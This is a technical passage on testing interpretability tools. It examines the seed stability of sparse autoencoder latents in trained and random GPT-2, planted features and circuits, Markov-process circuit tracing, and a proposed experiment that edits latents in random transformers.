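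In the trained GPT-2, about half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Removing some of the stable latents harmed the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The team then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share fell sharply, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. The latents could still score high on detection, the whole-passage counterpart of fuzzing. This is strong evidence against attaching much meaning to any one latent of a random network, since another run would have produced a different set with explanations that sound just as good.

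It is weaker evidence that the latents are artifacts of the tool. These autoencoders had 16,384 latents, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If a random GPT-2 mostly carries one vector per token, about three tokens have to share each latent, and which tokens are grouped together could depend on the seed. Each autoencoder also used 64 latents at a time, although one or a few might be enough for a single token's vector. Many different dictionaries could then rebuild the same activations.

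Heap and colleagues used autoencoders with 64 latents per dimension and found mostly latents that each respond to a single token. Repeating the seed test with a dictionary larger than the vocabulary and fewer active latents would show whether these latents recur across seeds, as they should if the real-structure reading is correct.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Two runs can also find entirely different latents that span the same space. Suppose three latents from one run point at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, and three from another run point at 60°, 180° and 300° in the same plane. Each latent is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none match. But either set can rebuild every point in the plane from at most two latents. For example, a point at 60° takes one latent from the second set, or equal amounts of the 0° and 120° latents from the first.

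Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in the trained GPT-2, where the main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. They then built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the space they occupied matched across runs much better than chance.

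Gerasimov and colleagues report these subspace results for the trained model and the artificial data, but not for the random GPT-2. Repeating the measurement on the random GPT-2 would require a careful baseline. Even in the trained model, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size captures 60% of a vector's squared length on average. If the random network's latents filled nearly all the dimensions, the subspaces from different runs would automatically overlap almost completely.

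If the agreement exceeded that baseline, it would support a weak form of the real-structure reading. The tool would have correctly found where the activations vary, but the label on any single latent would still depend on the seed, which is the non-identifiability that the third view describes.

A result can also recur for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. For example, an edge detector draws the same picture every time. An autoencoder's stability also depends partly on how researchers train it. On the same layer of GPT-2, an older type of autoencoder that penalises the total activity of the latents had 81% stable latents and hardly any unstable ones, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately. Recurrence is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement.

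### Planted features

None of these experiments has a known right answer to check against. Researchers can supply one by building the data or the network themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right number of active ones. When every feature was equally common, the type of autoencoder in the table above explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine above 0.8 with it. Two other recent types also recovered almost none, while a fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

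This is stronger evidence for the unreliable-tool reading than any similarity between trained and random networks, because the features were there and most of the autoencoders missed them. It also shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the features.

Heap and colleagues had recovered planted features almost perfectly, but their features were much less crowded. *k* log(*L*/*k*), which indicates roughly how many dimensions sparse data needs, was about 23 for their data, and they had 256 dimensions. In this experiment it is about 100, and there are only 100 dimensions. TopK's success shows that the task was possible, and the failures may be due more to crowded features than to a general weakness of autoencoders. Nobody knows how crowded the features of a real language model are.

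### Planted circuits

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the score researchers use to choose between circuits. They used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of models with known circuits, and four language-model tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They made rival circuits of exactly the same size by swapping parts of each circuit for other parts of the model.

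The score, called faithfulness, measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's after the researcher replaces the signals outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues compared it with a separate standard, which was how often the circuit gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. For this standard, they always replaced the outside signals with signals from other prompts.

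When the score used this kind of replacement too, it rated the worse of two rivals higher in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. Most of these mistakes were minor, with a median loss of about half a percentage point. Replacing the signals with zeros worked much worse. In one task, the score rated a worse rival above the known circuit in 72% of comparisons, and on average those rivals agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often than the circuit did.

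Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replaced signals, which change the conditions under which the circuit operates. Putting back some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that had persisted on new prompts. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the available groups of connections. Their standard also relies on replaced signals, so someone who preferred zeros could dispute it. But the known InterpBench circuits agree with their full models at least 97% of the time by this standard, which is a good reason to trust it.

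A high faithfulness score is weak evidence of a mechanism in a random network, because the wrong circuit can score higher than the right one even when both are candidates. The test does not measure how much of a planted circuit a discovery method recovers. A circuit can give the right answers while containing only one of two pathways, as in the earlier example with A and B.

### A planted process and an untrained control

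*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) built a known mechanism into the training data and included an untrained network in the comparison. The data came from a hidden Markov model that moved between four hidden states with fixed probabilities and produced one of six visible symbols at each step. Small transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as is possible without seeing the states.

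The tool sorts a network's activations into four clusters and counts how often each cluster follows each of the others. If the clusters correspond to the hidden states, these counts should give the process's true transition probabilities. The table shows the error as KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match. The three settings differ only in how clearly the symbols reveal the state.

| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled cluster labels |
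|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy setting, the tool correctly recovered the process from both the trained and random networks, about equally well. Three of the four states each usually produce their own symbol, and a random network passes on the latest symbol, so its activations already fall into groups that resemble the states. This is the clearest case for the real-structure reading so far, because the right answer is known and the tool found it in an untrained network. It is also a warning, because the same result from the trained network alone would have looked like evidence that training had produced the states.

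The architecture seems to have helped. Clustering the last four symbols directly gave an error of 1.03 in the easy setting, presumably because this gives older symbols the same weight as the latest one. A control that used only the latest symbol would be a fairer test of what the input provides.

In the medium setting, the trained network did better for all five seeds, so training added something that the tool could detect. In the hard setting, the tool found nothing in either network, although the trained network's predictions were still close to the best possible. That network may have represented the probabilities of the states in a smooth way that doesn't divide into four groups. If so, a tool that always returns four groups will give a misleading answer. The tool also relied on being given the number of states and labelled examples for matching clusters to them, which wouldn't be available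 with a real language model.

Abdullah X also edited the trained networks by swapping in activations from other sequences. In the easy setting, activations from a different cluster changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.236, compared with 0.009 for activations from the same cluster. In the hard setting, both effects were tiny. He reports these edits only for the trained networks, so they don't show whether the clusters in the untrained network affect its later computation.

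### Editing a latent in a random network

An edit could show this for latents as well, but it is harder to design for a random network because its outputs have no meaning that an explanation could predict. Its later activations still depend on its earlier ones in a definite way, though. If a latent's explanation is "active on the word record", then turning the latent on should affect later layers in much the same way as putting the word "record" in the text. An experiment along these lines could have five steps:

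1. Train a sparse autoencoder on an early layer of a random transformer, obtain explanations for 200 randomly chosen latents, and change nothing about the autoencoder or the explanations afterwards.
2. Give each explanation to a language model that has no other information about the latent. Have it write one new passage with the property and ten that differ only in lacking it, such as "a record number of visitors" and "a large number of visitors".
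3. Run all the passages through the network. Subtract the average later activations for the ten passages from those for the first passage. The result, Δ_text, is the change that the explanation predicts.
4. Run the ten passages again with the latent turned on, at a strength that it reaches in ordinary text. The average change in later activations is Δ_edit.
5. Compute the cosine between Δ_text and Δ_edit, then repeat this with the explanation of a different latent.

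Using ten passages reduces the effect of the words that "record" replaces. With a single alternative, such as "large", Δ_text would also include the removal of "large". Even a perfect latent would then reach a cosine of only about 0.71 if the two words had unrelated vectors of equal length and the later layers were roughly linear. Averaging over ten alternatives raises this to about 0.95.

This test can also be too easy to pass, because the residual stream carries an edit to the last layer even if no block in between changes its output in response. The comparison should therefore use only what the later blocks add.

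The unreliable-tool reading predicts that a latent's own explanation will predict the change no better than another latent's. On the real-structure reading, it should do clearly better, at least if it names a single word. The test would also catch faulty explanations that fuzzing misses, perhaps including "polite expressions of gratitude" for the latent that was active on "cou". If that latent really responds to "cou", turning it on should not affect later layers the way adding "thanks" does.

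Explanations that depend on context make a harder test. For a latent that supposedly marks house numbers, the test passages could contain the same "4" after a street name and after the word "page". A trained model might pass this test, while a random one should mostly fail.

The interchange interventions on random Pythia models come closest to this experiment, but their alignment map was trained on the results of the swaps. RAVEL likewise uses training to choose which latents to replace. In this experiment, the researcher fits nothing after writing the explanations, so the tool cannot learn the answer.

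A successful experiment would show that a random transformer's later layers respond to information about a word as the explanation implies. That is more than a detection score can show, but less than people usually mean by a mechanism. The result would not reach the top of the scale that Shi and colleagues use for claims about features, because a random transformer has no behaviour worth explaining.

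### Following latents through training

Researchers can also test networks partway through training, rather than only random and fully trained ones. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights at various points in training, and the tool can be run on each. If its score doesn't depend on learning, the score should stay level while the model's abilities grow, as the scores of the most flexible alignment maps did on the name task. If the tool detects real structure, latents for single words should exist from the first checkpoint, and latents that depend on context should appear at about the time the model starts to use context.

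It is hard to tell whether two checkpoints contain the same latent. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods on transformers that classify images. The first applies an autoencoder from one checkpoint to all the others and checks whether each latent still ranks the images in the same order. A low correlation between rankings can mean that the feature has disappeared or only that its direction has rotated. The second trains a new autoencoder at each checkpoint and looks for the latent with the most similar ranking. This method tolerates rotation but requires both autoencoders to have found the feature, which the seed experiments show is far from certain.

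Järve and colleagues use whichever method gives the higher similarity. They find that features change layers mostly early in training, more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones, and that deeper layers settle sooner. Taking the higher of two similarities, one of which is already the best among many latents, will make even unrelated networks look somewhat alike. Two baselines would help. Two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint would show how often a latent is missing by chance, and a second network trained from different random weights would show how much similarity comes from the images and the architecture alone.

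Timing also can't show which part of the model a new latent depends on, because the embeddings and the layers learn together. If related words move closer together in the embedding table, an autoencoder might find a latent for animals even if the layers contributed nothing. A researcher could test this by training a model with its embeddings frozen at their random starting values. Any latent for animals in that model would have to depend on what the layers learned.
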